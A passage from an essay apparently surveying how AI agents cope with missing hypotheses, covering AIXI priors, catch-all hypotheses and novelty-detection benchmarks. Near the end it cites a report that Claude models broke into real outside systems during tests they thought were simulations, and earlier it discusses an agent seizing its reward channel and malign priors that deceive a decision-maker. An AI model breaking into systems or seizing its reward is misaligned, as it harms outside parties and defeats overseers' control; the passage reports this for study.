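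The most striking example is the "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. It includes an environment that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05. This prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent presses left, both parts make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of ten to one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so pressing right has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.091. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from pressing left, it will keep pressing left.

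Suppose the left button pays 0.11 each time and the right button pays 1. The agent gets 0.11 forever, while someone tossing a coin at each step would average 0.555. The agent's hypothesis space contains the true environment, so this is a counterexample to the claim that enlarging wins whenever the enlarged space contains the truth. It is fair to object that nobody would choose such a prior, but that defense depends on choosing a good prior rather than on including everything. For prediction, the choice of machine changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result can hold for AIXI without further assumptions about the machine. They mention that extra exploration or built-in optimism can reduce the problem, but these change how the agent acts, not its hypothesis space.

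Another of their priors makes every policy equally good over a fixed lifetime. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so on average the actions make no difference. They admit this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

Leike and Hutter also prove that, in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal (their term for admissible), because for any two policies that differ, some environment rewards the choice that one makes and the other doesn't. The same reasoning covers policies that randomize, because an environment can reward whichever action a soft optimizer takes more often than a maximizer does. This counts against the universal claim, since once the list of possible worlds includes every computable one, a soft optimizer beats any given maximizer in at least one of them, unless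 the two behave identically. A defender of the claim can compare averages over environments instead, but those averages depend on the machine.

A universal prior might also include hypotheses in which intelligent beings deliberately mislead the agent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that short programs can simulate whole universes, some of which would contain such beings. They might work out that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make part of their own universe match the data this decision-maker sees, and choose when to make it differ. If the program for their universe is short enough, this hypothesis could have more weight than an accurate description of the decision-maker's world.

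One reply is that such a hypothesis must predict as well as the truth until their predictions differ, and then it loses its weight. The error bound therefore limits how often the agent can be fooled. In practice, an approximation with a time limit would also exclude programs that have to simulate a universe for billions of years. But the bound limits the number of errors, not the harm they do, so one well-timed error might be enough to do serious harm. It seems very hard to estimate how much weight these hypotheses would have.

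### An agent inside the world

AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't suspect that the game is simulating the player. A real agent is part of its world, but AIXI's hypothesis space doesn't include any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in that space.

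Wyeth and Hutter examined the obvious repair, in which the agent uses one universal prior to predict both its own actions and its observations. In their simplest test, each observation copies the action before it. Yet for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. An adversary constructs these sequences using the agent's predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent choosing its own actions would ever produce one. They also show that the agent can learn any deterministic environment if it rescales its predictions to add up to 1.

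The difficulty is clearest when two agents must predict each other. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game come close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

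Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the grain of truth problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other actually does. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than what it models.

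The proposed solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Given a description of a program and a threshold *p*, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. It may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*, which avoids a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is allowed. Similarly, a program designed to use Putnam's trick against a predictor of this kind ends up behaving randomly, and the predictor can learn that it does.

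Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but one such oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it and give a provisional answer at any time, with no indication of how good the answer is. That is still better than AIXI, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as not even limit-computable unless one settles for nearly optimal actions.

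The agents can still act badly when their priors contain a grain of truth. In an unfamiliar environment, one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, so an agent that maximizes expected reward may avoid exploring and never correct its prior. Leike and colleagues showed that the agents converge to near-equilibrium play if they instead use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This result does not guarantee safety, because it compares the agent with the best play available from its current position and leaves out any damage the agent did while exploring.

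Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behavior, as does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to agents that are part of their world, but they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it makes it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

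In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) asks what happens when a hypothesis covers only part of the world. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum proves that the reflective version always learns it, with a total squared error of at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule in bits, plus a constant. The result also covers rules that only confine a probability to a range. This is encouraging because an agent can learn the regularities it has hypotheses for without needing a hypothesis for everything else. The guarantee does not cover harm in the part of the world that the rule leaves open.

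### When the missing piece is a value

All these results are about predicting observations. Better predictions would have helped the colonial governor foresee the cobra breeding, but Armstrong's robot could have predicted exactly which vases it would crush and still crushed them, because its reward gave it no reason to avoid them.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI so that it can maximize any of a wide class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations. The universal prior supplies the probabilities of the histories, and the designer separately supplies the utility function. If the designer leaves out something people care about, better probabilities will only help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

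Some hypotheses in Levin's version of the prior stop producing output, so the agent must decide what a history that ends is worth. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step and a risky one gives 2, but each risky action has a one-half chance of ending the history. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent treats the ending as death, with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it ignores the possibility of an ending and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, always taking the risk is worth 2. The agent would therefore choose differently under the two interpretations, even if its observations so far were the same.

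A defender could plausibly argue that people's values affect what they say and do, so a good enough predictor of observations will have to model those values. Such an agent might predict very accurately that the owners of the vases will complain, but to act on that prediction it needs a rule connecting complaints to what is good, and the universal prior doesn't contain one. Making reward part of the observations, as the original AIXI does, leaves a similar problem. One hypothesis might be that reward depends on what people value, and another that it depends on who controls the reward channel. The two make the same predictions as long as the designers control the channel and reward only what they value, but they imply very different best actions for an agent that can seize the channel.

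A designer could instead put a universal prior on utility functions, since a program can map a history to a number as well as to a prediction. But the bound of K ln 2 relies on hypotheses losing weight when they assign low probability to what the agent then observes. A utility function assigns no probabilities to observations, so no observation can count against it until someone specifies how people's values affect what they do.

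## Does adding a hypothesis for the unknown start a regress?

An agent that can't list every hypothesis can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, that the truth is something not on its list. The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the idea in 1970. A catch-all takes far less work than a universal prior because nobody has to write down the hypotheses it covers. It also completes the list by logic alone, since the truth is either on the original list or it isn't.

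To use the catch-all like any other hypothesis, the agent needs a prior for it and a likelihood, which is the probability of the agent's observations if the catch-all were true. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can supply either.

### Two missing numbers

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, compares the catch-all to a container of unknown size that holds an unknown number of names for theories nobody has conceived. Scientists judge a theory's initial plausibility partly by its simplicity and scope, which they can't assess without knowing its content. Betting doesn't always solve this problem. A person can bet on whether the next theory in some field will be true without knowing what it is, but someone asked to bet on the seventh theory from now may reasonably answer that they have no idea.

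De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing its content. If the wrapped book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how often physicists have abandoned successful theories has reason to think that nobody has formulated the true one yet. Many ordinary hypotheses are harder to assess than these. De Canson adds that a standard Bayesian must include a catch-all, because anyone who gives a probability to "a novel or poems" must also give one to its negation.

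This is a good answer about the prior, at least where there is a track record. Romanovskiy accepts a similar argument for fundamental physics but doubts that it extends to, say, theories about where syphilis came from. The likelihood is harder to estimate. We can guess from the friend's taste that the book is unusual, but not how long it will take to read.

An example in *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) shows how much depends on the likelihood. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.00032 for a careless kitchen and 10^−10 for a clean one, so the evidence favors carelessness by 3.2 million to one. The inspector then realizes that the test strips may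 be contaminated.

Suppose the inspector had started with a catch-all at 1 percent and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. If five positives were certain under the catch-all, its probability would now be about 98 percent. If each test had an even chance of being positive under the catch-all, its probability would be about 66 percent, and if five positives were impossible, it would be zero. The catch-all includes contaminated strips, but it also includes countless explanations that make five positives unlikely. The inspector cannot average over explanations that nobody has thought of.

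The likelihood under the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. If the only hypothesis on the list is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the pregnancy test's false-positive rate is the likelihood of a positive result. Romanovskiy contrasts this with the catch-all for a theory of particle physics, which has no such figure.

### A thousand suspects

Similarly, an agent choosing among plans has to know how much each plan would be worth if the catch-all were true. Suppose the agent with the 1,000 plans becomes certain that exactly one of them does a hidden harm of 200, and thinks each plan is equally likely to be the harmful one. Every plan's expected value falls by 200/1,000, or 0.2. Plan 1,000 drops from 10 to 9.8 and plan 999 from 9.99 to 9.79, so the agent still picks plan 1,000 and still ends up at −190. Changing the probability of the catch-all or the size of the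 harm changes the reduction, but the ranking stays the same as long as the reduction is equal for every plan.

The agent's hypothesis space now contains the truth, and the agent gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This is another counterexample to the claim that enlarging the hypothesis space works better than optimizing less hard whenever the enlarged space contains the truth. It doesn't require a strange prior like the one that kept an agent pressing the left button.

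A catch-all hypothesis can change the agent's choice only if it makes some plans more suspect than others. The agent needn't know what the harm is or how it comes about. In the following table, the agent is certain that one plan in a suspect group does the harm, and thinks each plan in the group is equally likely to be harmful. The last column assumes the harmful plan is in fact plan 1,000.

| Suspect group | Expected value of plan 1,000 | Best plan outside the group | Agent's choice | True value |
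|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 9.8 | None | Plan 1,000 | −190 |
| Top 200 | 9 | Plan 800, worth 8 | Plan 1,000 | −190 |
| Top 100 | 8 | Plan 900, worth 9 | Plan 900 | 9 |
| Top 10 | −10 | Plan 990, worth 9.90 | Plan 990 | 9.90 |

If the agent suspects that one of the top 100 plans is harmful, it switches to a safe one and gets 9, which is better than the 7.505 a quantilizer averages over the same 100 plans. If it suspects the top 200 instead, it doesn't switch. When the group is larger than 141 plans, even certainty that one of them is harmful doesn't make the agent switch. With less certainty, the group has to be smaller. For the top 100, the agent switches only if it gives the catch-all a probability above one half, and for the top 10 it needs only 0.5 percent.

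A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 200 plans averages 8.005, so here it benefits from a suspicion that is too vague to help the maximizer. But if the harm were equally likely to be in any of those 200 plans, choosing plan 1,000 would be better, with an average of 9. The maximizer does badly because the harm is concentrated at the top and its catch-all hypothesis doesn't reflect that.

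### Suspicion that falls unevenly

People often have reason to suspect one option more than another. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give the example of a patient choosing between a drug that doctors have used for years and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Either drug may succeed or fail, but the new one may also have a long-term side effect that nobody can yet describe. They add a consequence meaning "none of the above" and give it a utility. They prove that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility with this one extra utility included.

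Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the old drug succeeds 60 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. A patient who considers only success and failure takes the new drug. Now suppose the patient thinks the new drug has a 10 percent chance of an unknown side effect with utility *u*, and otherwise works as before. Its expected utility becomes 0.63 + 0.1*u*, so the patient stays with the old drug if *u* is below −0.3. If the old drug had the same 10 percent chance of this effect, its expected utility would be 0.54 + 0.1*u*, and the patient would take the new drug whatever the value of *u*.

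Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a similar choice about solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to use it in every situation on their list and still refuse because of situations missing from the list. When choosing a pension fund, the same person can ignore the possibility of a meteorite that kills everyone, since it would affect every fund equally.

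For Karni and Vierø, the utility of the unknown reflects an emotion, such as fear or excitement about discovery. Steele and Stefánsson think people can also base it on evidence, for instance that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems. Their interpretation gives a designer something to estimate. But on either interpretation, the theory only makes the agent act consistently on its attitude to the unknown before the discovery, and doesn't guarantee that the agent worries about the right option.

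Steele and Stefánsson also disagree with de Canson about what a catch-all can contain. They doubt that anyone can have in mind *all* the other ways the world might be, so their catch-all covers only what the agent suspects it has left out. An agent unaware of its own unawareness suspects no omissions, and they don't think its model should include a catch-all. An agent like the colonial governor, who was certain of the model, would then get no protection.

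### Beliefs about mistaken beliefs

A designer could tell the agent that harm is most likely among the plans with the highest proxy rewards. But that belief about how the agent's model fails may also leave out the truth. If the harm is in plan 900, an agent that suspects the top 100 plans chooses plan 900 and ends up at −191.

The AI Safety Camp team called this a second-level Goodhart's law in the *AISC team report*, since the agent's beliefs are themselves a proxy. Modeling how those beliefs go wrong would only add a third level, and so on. The team hoped that the first step of Bayesian reasoning would leave a smaller gap than the original proxy did, but suspected that further steps wouldn't help. They tentatively argued that an agent's estimate should already include everything it knows, so if a second layer improves the estimate, the agent must have done a poor job on the first.

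The team illustrated the problem with simulated safe and unsafe actions. The proxy was a good guide to the true value of safe actions but nearly useless for unsafe ones. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could have avoided them, but one relying on an estimated distribution still faced a Goodhart effect. This led the team to consider soft optimizers.

The regress is harmless in one respect. Suppose an agent thinks plan 1,000 is equally likely to have a 0.1 percent or a 0.3 percent chance of doing harm. For a single choice, this is the same as thinking the chance is 0.2 percent. Any stack of beliefs about beliefs reduces to one set of probabilities in this way, so the agent doesn't have to work through infinitely many levels before it can act. The regress also leaves no logical gap. On de Canson's account, someone who learns about short stories splits "something else" into "short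 stories" and "something else still", and the possibilities are complete both before and after the split.

A regress is vicious only if further reflection fails to move the final probabilities in the right direction. Suppose each round of self-criticism has an even chance of exposing the harm in plan 1,000, whatever the earlier rounds missed, and the agent switches to plan 999 if it finds the harm. The expected hidden harm is 200 with no rounds, 100 after one and 50 after two. After seven rounds it is about 1.6, less than the 2 that a quantilizer risks by picking from the top 100 plans. After ten it is just below the trusted baseline's 0.2. This regress is not vicious, because each round halves the remaining expected harm.

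Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that every round misses the harm for the same reason, perhaps because the harm depends on something nobody measures. Adding more rounds then never brings the expected harm below 20. This seems closer to real unawareness, since an agent that lacks a concept when it builds its model will usually still lack it when it checks the model.

But the team's argument is too pessimistic about rounds that bring in new information. Armstrong's robot improved its estimate by noticing that its designers kept underestimating how many objects people value. A belief about one's own errors can be useful when it comes from a record of those errors, but rethinking the same model is a much less useful source.

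### Learning from earlier surprises

Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for using such a record, called Awareness Reflection. When an agent expects to become aware of more possibilities, with nothing else about its information or rationality changing, its probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. Suppose someone planning a day at the beach gives sun a 40 percent chance, cloud 40 percent and some other weather 20 percent. If they expect that working out what the other weather might be would reduce their confidence in sun to 30 percent, they should reduce it now. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer a series of bets that they would accept but that would be sure to lose them money.

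Bayesians can treat "black swans", events with large effects that nobody foresaw, in much the same way. An agent can't predict the event, but it can consider which way such surprises usually push its estimates and adjust them now. Suppose that whenever the agent has thought longer about its top-ranked plan, its estimate has fallen by an average of 3, while its estimates for the plans around number 900 have hardly changed. If plan 1,000 is now ranked top, the agent should value it at about 7 and choose a lower-ranked plan, even though it doesn't know what is wrong with plan 1,000.

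If the agent can't tell whether surprises will raise or lower its estimates, the estimates don't change, but it has a reason to wait and gather information. Even the vague catch-all is therefore useful when the agent can inspect a plan before carrying it out. If each plan is equally likely to be the harmful one, there is one chance in a thousand that inspecting plan 1,000 will save the agent about 200, so the inspection is worth nearly 0.2, but only if it would reveal a kind of harm that nobody has imagined.

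Neither approach guarantees that the agent will avoid the harm. Awareness Reflection removes only changes of mind that the agent can predict, and an agent whose earlier top-ranked plans all turned out well will predict none.

### When the missing hypothesis arrives

Once someone has thought of the missing hypothesis, the agent needs a rule for adding it. The best-known rule, Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*, requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) describes someone who thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow and then realizes there might be mist. Both old probabilities may fall to make room for mist, but cold rain should remain four times as likely as cold snow.

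Mahtani also gives a counterexample. A guest in a flat hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, a tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore each have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between the two probabilities has to stay the same, they must remain equal, which leaves a probability of zero that the other tenant is singing.

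Mahtani argues that restricting which ratios the rule applies to doesn't save it in general. A person who believes that every ten-pence coin has a lion on its tails side may learn that some have Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at one half, but in the singing case, the probability that the landlord is singing should probably fall. The two cases have the same formal structure, so the right answer depends on what the person was already disposed to believe about the new possibility. Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get, or what to do before anyone has thought of that hypothesis. Karni and Vierø's earlier model had no "none of the above" option, so an agent following it would always act as if its list were complete.

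Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the ratio rule with a catch-all and call the result *open-minded Bayesianism*. They accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood. In their "vocal" version, symbols stand in for the missing numbers. The inspector can't calculate how probable a careless kitchen is, but can calculate that it is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. In their "silent" version, the agent calculates every probability on the assumption that the truth is on the current list. When a new hypothesis arrives, the silent agent chooses how probable it now is, and the old evidence may not affect that choice. The vocal agent takes the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior and checks it against the old evidence. If the strips are contaminated, five positive tests are certain, which makes them 3,125 times as probable as they would be if the kitchen were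 careless.

This works well for its purpose, judging scientific theories, but it gives a maximizer little help before the new hypothesis arrives. A vocal agent can't calculate a plan's expected value if the calculation contains unknown symbols. A silent agent can calculate it only by leaving out the catch-all, so it chooses plan 1,000.

The philosopher John Earman worried that if every new theory takes its prior from the catch-all, later theories will get priors too small to have a chance. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10 percent and each new hypothesis takes half of what is left. The eleventh gets about 0.0049 percent, slightly less than the one in 20,000 at which the agent would avoid plan 1,000. Romanovskiy replies on behalf of Wenmackers and Romeijn that strong evidence can make up for a tiny prior. The contaminated-strips hypothesis would become more probable than the careless-kitchen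 hypothesis even if it started out a thousand times less likely. The reply works only if the evidence arrives before the agent has to choose. Karni and Vierø's later model also allows the catch-all to grow after a discovery. The discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn, whereas the exploration of the Earth left fewer regions to find.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an agent that keeps adding hypotheses will eventually predict correctly. If the agent adds the true hypothesis and only a limited number of others after it, its predictions almost surely converge on the true probabilities. Adding false hypotheses forever can prevent this. In their example, each observation has a 90 percent chance of being a 1. The agent keeps adding hypotheses that predict a 0 with certainty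 and giving them a probability somewhat above 10 percent, so its probability for a 0 never settles at the correct 10 percent.

Testing new hypotheses against old data doesn't solve this, because people can design a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen. After ten observations, a hypothesis that fits them perfectly may need a prior of only one in 200 to end up with a probability above 10 percent. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee with two constraints. New hypotheses must take their priors from a limited reserve, and the agent must treat each one as having predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. But the second constraint removes the credit that the contaminated-strips hypothesis got from the five tests, which was the kind of support Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain.

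Sterkenburg and de Heide don't address how people come up with new hypotheses or when they should look for them. Their guarantee concerns long-run predictions and applies only once the true hypothesis is on the list, so the agent may carry out plan 1,000 before the guarantee takes effect.

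## Can a system notice what its model lacks and add it in time?

Engineers who build agents for changing environments have them look for a new hypothesis when predictions fail. The agent predicts what each action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If the mismatch is large or keeps recurring, the agent flags it, revises its model and plans again. This method, called novelty detection, avoids the regress described in the previous section because the agent needs no prior for the unknown. But it works only if what the model omits shows up in the agent's observations early enough for the agent to respond.

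### A door with a new lock

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe one such agent, WorldCloner, in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*. It has to reach a goal square on a small grid, for example by picking up a key and unlocking a door. A neural network chooses its actions, and a separate list of rules predicts their effects. Each rule consists of a range of situations, an action and the change that follows. One rule might predict that moving forward when the square ahead is empty puts the agent one square further on.

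The agent learns these rules from experience. When it sees a familiar change in a new situation, it widens the rule's range to include that situation. When a rule gives a wrong prediction, perhaps because there is a wall ahead, the agent splits the range around the exception and adds a new rule for that case. In an empty grid, the agent's predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps.

Once the agent performs well, it stops learning and treats a broken rule as a sign that the world has changed. It detects a change if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions keep failing in the same situation. Suppose the yellow key has always opened the door, and the experimenters change the lock so that only the blue key works. When the yellow key fails to open the door, the agent deletes the old rule and starts learning again.

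The agent can correct a rule after one observation, but its neural network needs much more practice. The agent therefore trains on a mixture of 60 percent real experience and 40 percent experience simulated from the corrected rules. With a larger share of simulated experience, it never fully recovered. In the simulation, it keeps reaching the door with the yellow key and gaining nothing, so it gradually comes to prefer other actions and eventually tries the blue key.

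The comparison agents were PPO, a standard learning method with no model of the world, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy entirely inside a neural world model. The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
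| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |

Correcting the rules was quick, but relearning how to act took a very long time for a grid of only eight by eight squares. WorldCloner was no faster than DreamerV2 on the first two changes, though it needed far fewer policy updates (1.63 million against 382 million for the new key). There were also only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

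In the last row, the lava became harmless, which opened up a shortcut, but the old route still worked. DreamerV2 kept to the old route, never touched the lava, and hadn't found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. The other two agents found it because their behavior still varied a little, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react. Balloch and colleagues conclude that an agent may never encounter a change that lies off its usual path. This matters less for hidden harms than for hidden benefits, since a harm does no damage if the agent never goes near it. A hidden harm becomes dangerous when the agent finds a higher-scoring plan that leads somewhere new.

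### Secret changes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the SAIL-ON program to study AI systems that face sudden changes of this kind. A fair test has to keep the changes secret, because developers could otherwise build a detector specifically for them. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) report such a test in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*. Their agent played Monopoly, and a separate team at the University of Southern California invented new house rules for the game. The developers knew only that any rule or feature of the board might change.

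The agent stored the rules and the fixed facts about the board as a network of linked items, and raised an alarm whenever a link was new or missing. It detected 73.8 percent of the changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms.

Some of the changes it missed may not have mattered, since its win rate did not always fall in those games. Peng and colleagues couldn't check, because the outside team kept the missed changes secret for later tests. Monopoly also suits this kind of detector because a new street price contradicts a stored fact immediately, while a loaded die shows up only after many rolls. In a separate experiment, the changes did matter. Making many properties very expensive or free to land on cut a learning agent's win rate from about 48 percent to about 25 percent until it had retrained.

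Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison with *NovelGym*, a set of Minecraft-like grid worlds in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. They tested four agents on five changes, with ten runs of each. Two agents used a method from *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent follows a plan until a step fails, uses trial and error to get past that step, and then returns to the plan. The other two had learned the whole task by trial and error and kept learning.

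When a fence blocked the trees, the planning agents adapted in under 70,000 steps, while the others needed at least 700,000. Goel and colleagues write that the planners adapted faster to every change, but their results include an exception. When the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to fetch water, the simplest learner needed about 127,000 steps and the planners at least 252,000. Giving that learner an extra reward for curiosity slowed it to about 373,000 steps.

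In another test, the experimenters added a chest containing all the ingredients. The planning agents never reacted to it, because nothing in their plan had failed. A detector triggered by failure misses any change that leaves the current plan working, as happened with DreamerV2 and the harmless lava. Even the fastest recoveries from the harmful changes took more than 60,000 steps, and Goel and colleagues point out that a real robot would rarely get that much practice.

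### What counts as odd

A surprising observation does not always mean the model is missing something. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) distinguish novelties, which call for a new model, from outliers, rare events that the current model already allows. In poker, a royal flush is an outlier and a fifth ace is a novelty. A detector that measures only how improbable an observation is may flag both.

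Feeney and colleagues' dataset contains images from a modified Minecraft with 53 kinds of change, 51 of which are new objects, such as jukeboxes, that make no difference to the agent's task. The objects are also easy to miss, since they filled at least 1 percent of the picture in only about 17 percent of the test images from altered games. The researchers found that the detectors with the best overall scores could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most.

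False alarms matter a great deal when real novelties are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of novelties and wrongly flags only 1 percent of ordinary images. If one image in 10,000 contains a novelty, the detector will raise about 105 false alarms for every real one, and people will soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more novelties.

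Designers also have to decide what the detector compares. Goel and colleagues note that novelty is relative to the agent, and that the height of a lamp is new to a robot vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to its work. If the detector uses the same list of features as the model, it can react only to unexpected values of those features and may miss something important that the list omits.

An agent can fail to respond to evidence even when its hypothesis space includes the truth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models could already consider that hypothesis but gave it too little weight, so adding hypotheses would not have fixed the problem.

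### Actions nobody has thought of

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) work out how long an agent should keep looking for missing actions before it concludes that there are none left to find. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. In their version, the agent knows only some of its actions but realizes that there may be others. It has a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. A mathematician who stops to think about new proof techniques is exploring in this sense.

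Let D(*t*) be the probability that attempt *t* reveals a new action, given that one remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. The agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this.

In their example of a finite sum, D(*t*) is 1/(*t* + 1)², so the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

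(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

The probability that every attempt fails is 3/4 after one attempt and 2/3 after two, and it keeps falling toward 1/2 without reaching it. An agent that explores forever therefore has only an even chance of finding the action, even if it knows exactly what reward the action would give. If the chance of success on each attempt falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that *t* attempts all fail is 1/(*t* + 1), so 99 attempts reduce it to 1 percent.

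The URMAX algorithm explores in each state until the attempts' chances of success add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With ten states and a δ of 5 percent, the target is about 6.68. If every attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the agent reaches the target after 134 attempts. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it needs about 1,220. If the sum grows even more slowly, the time required can become exponential.

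This answer is clear, but it requires the agent to know D. That is a reasonable requirement for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, who can search the whole surface, but I see no way to estimate D for a kind of harm that nobody has imagined. The agent must also suspect that something is missing, and the colonial governor who offered the cobra bounty did not.

The theory is also better suited to missed opportunities than to hidden dangers. Halpern and colleagues say that unknown states cause no major problems, because the agent can deal with a new state when it gets there. But for the agent with the 1,000 plans, reaching the new state does the harm. URMAX also starts by assuming that any action it hasn't tried often enough gives the maximum reward, so it would deliberately carry out plan 1,000 many times. Its guarantee covers long-run average reward, which a single loss of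 200 over a million steps lowers by only 0.0002.

### Corrections a robot can't explain

Sometimes a person notices the omission first. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Each of its hypotheses about what people want assigns weights to a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop. When somebody pushes the arm, a standard robot looks for the weights that best explain the push. If the person cares about something outside those features, even the best weights may explain the push poorly.

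This robot therefore also estimates a number β, its confidence that its features can explain the person's behavior. It assumes that the probability of a human action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on what the person wants. A high β means the person nearly always chooses low-cost actions, and a β of zero means they act at random. If the person seems to be acting at random under every hypothesis, the robot infers that its hypothesis space probably lacks what the person wants.

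To estimate β from a push, the robot compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so confidence is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, but a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so confidence is low and the robot barely changes its weights. In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something outside the robot's model, but made no significant difference when they corrected something inside it.

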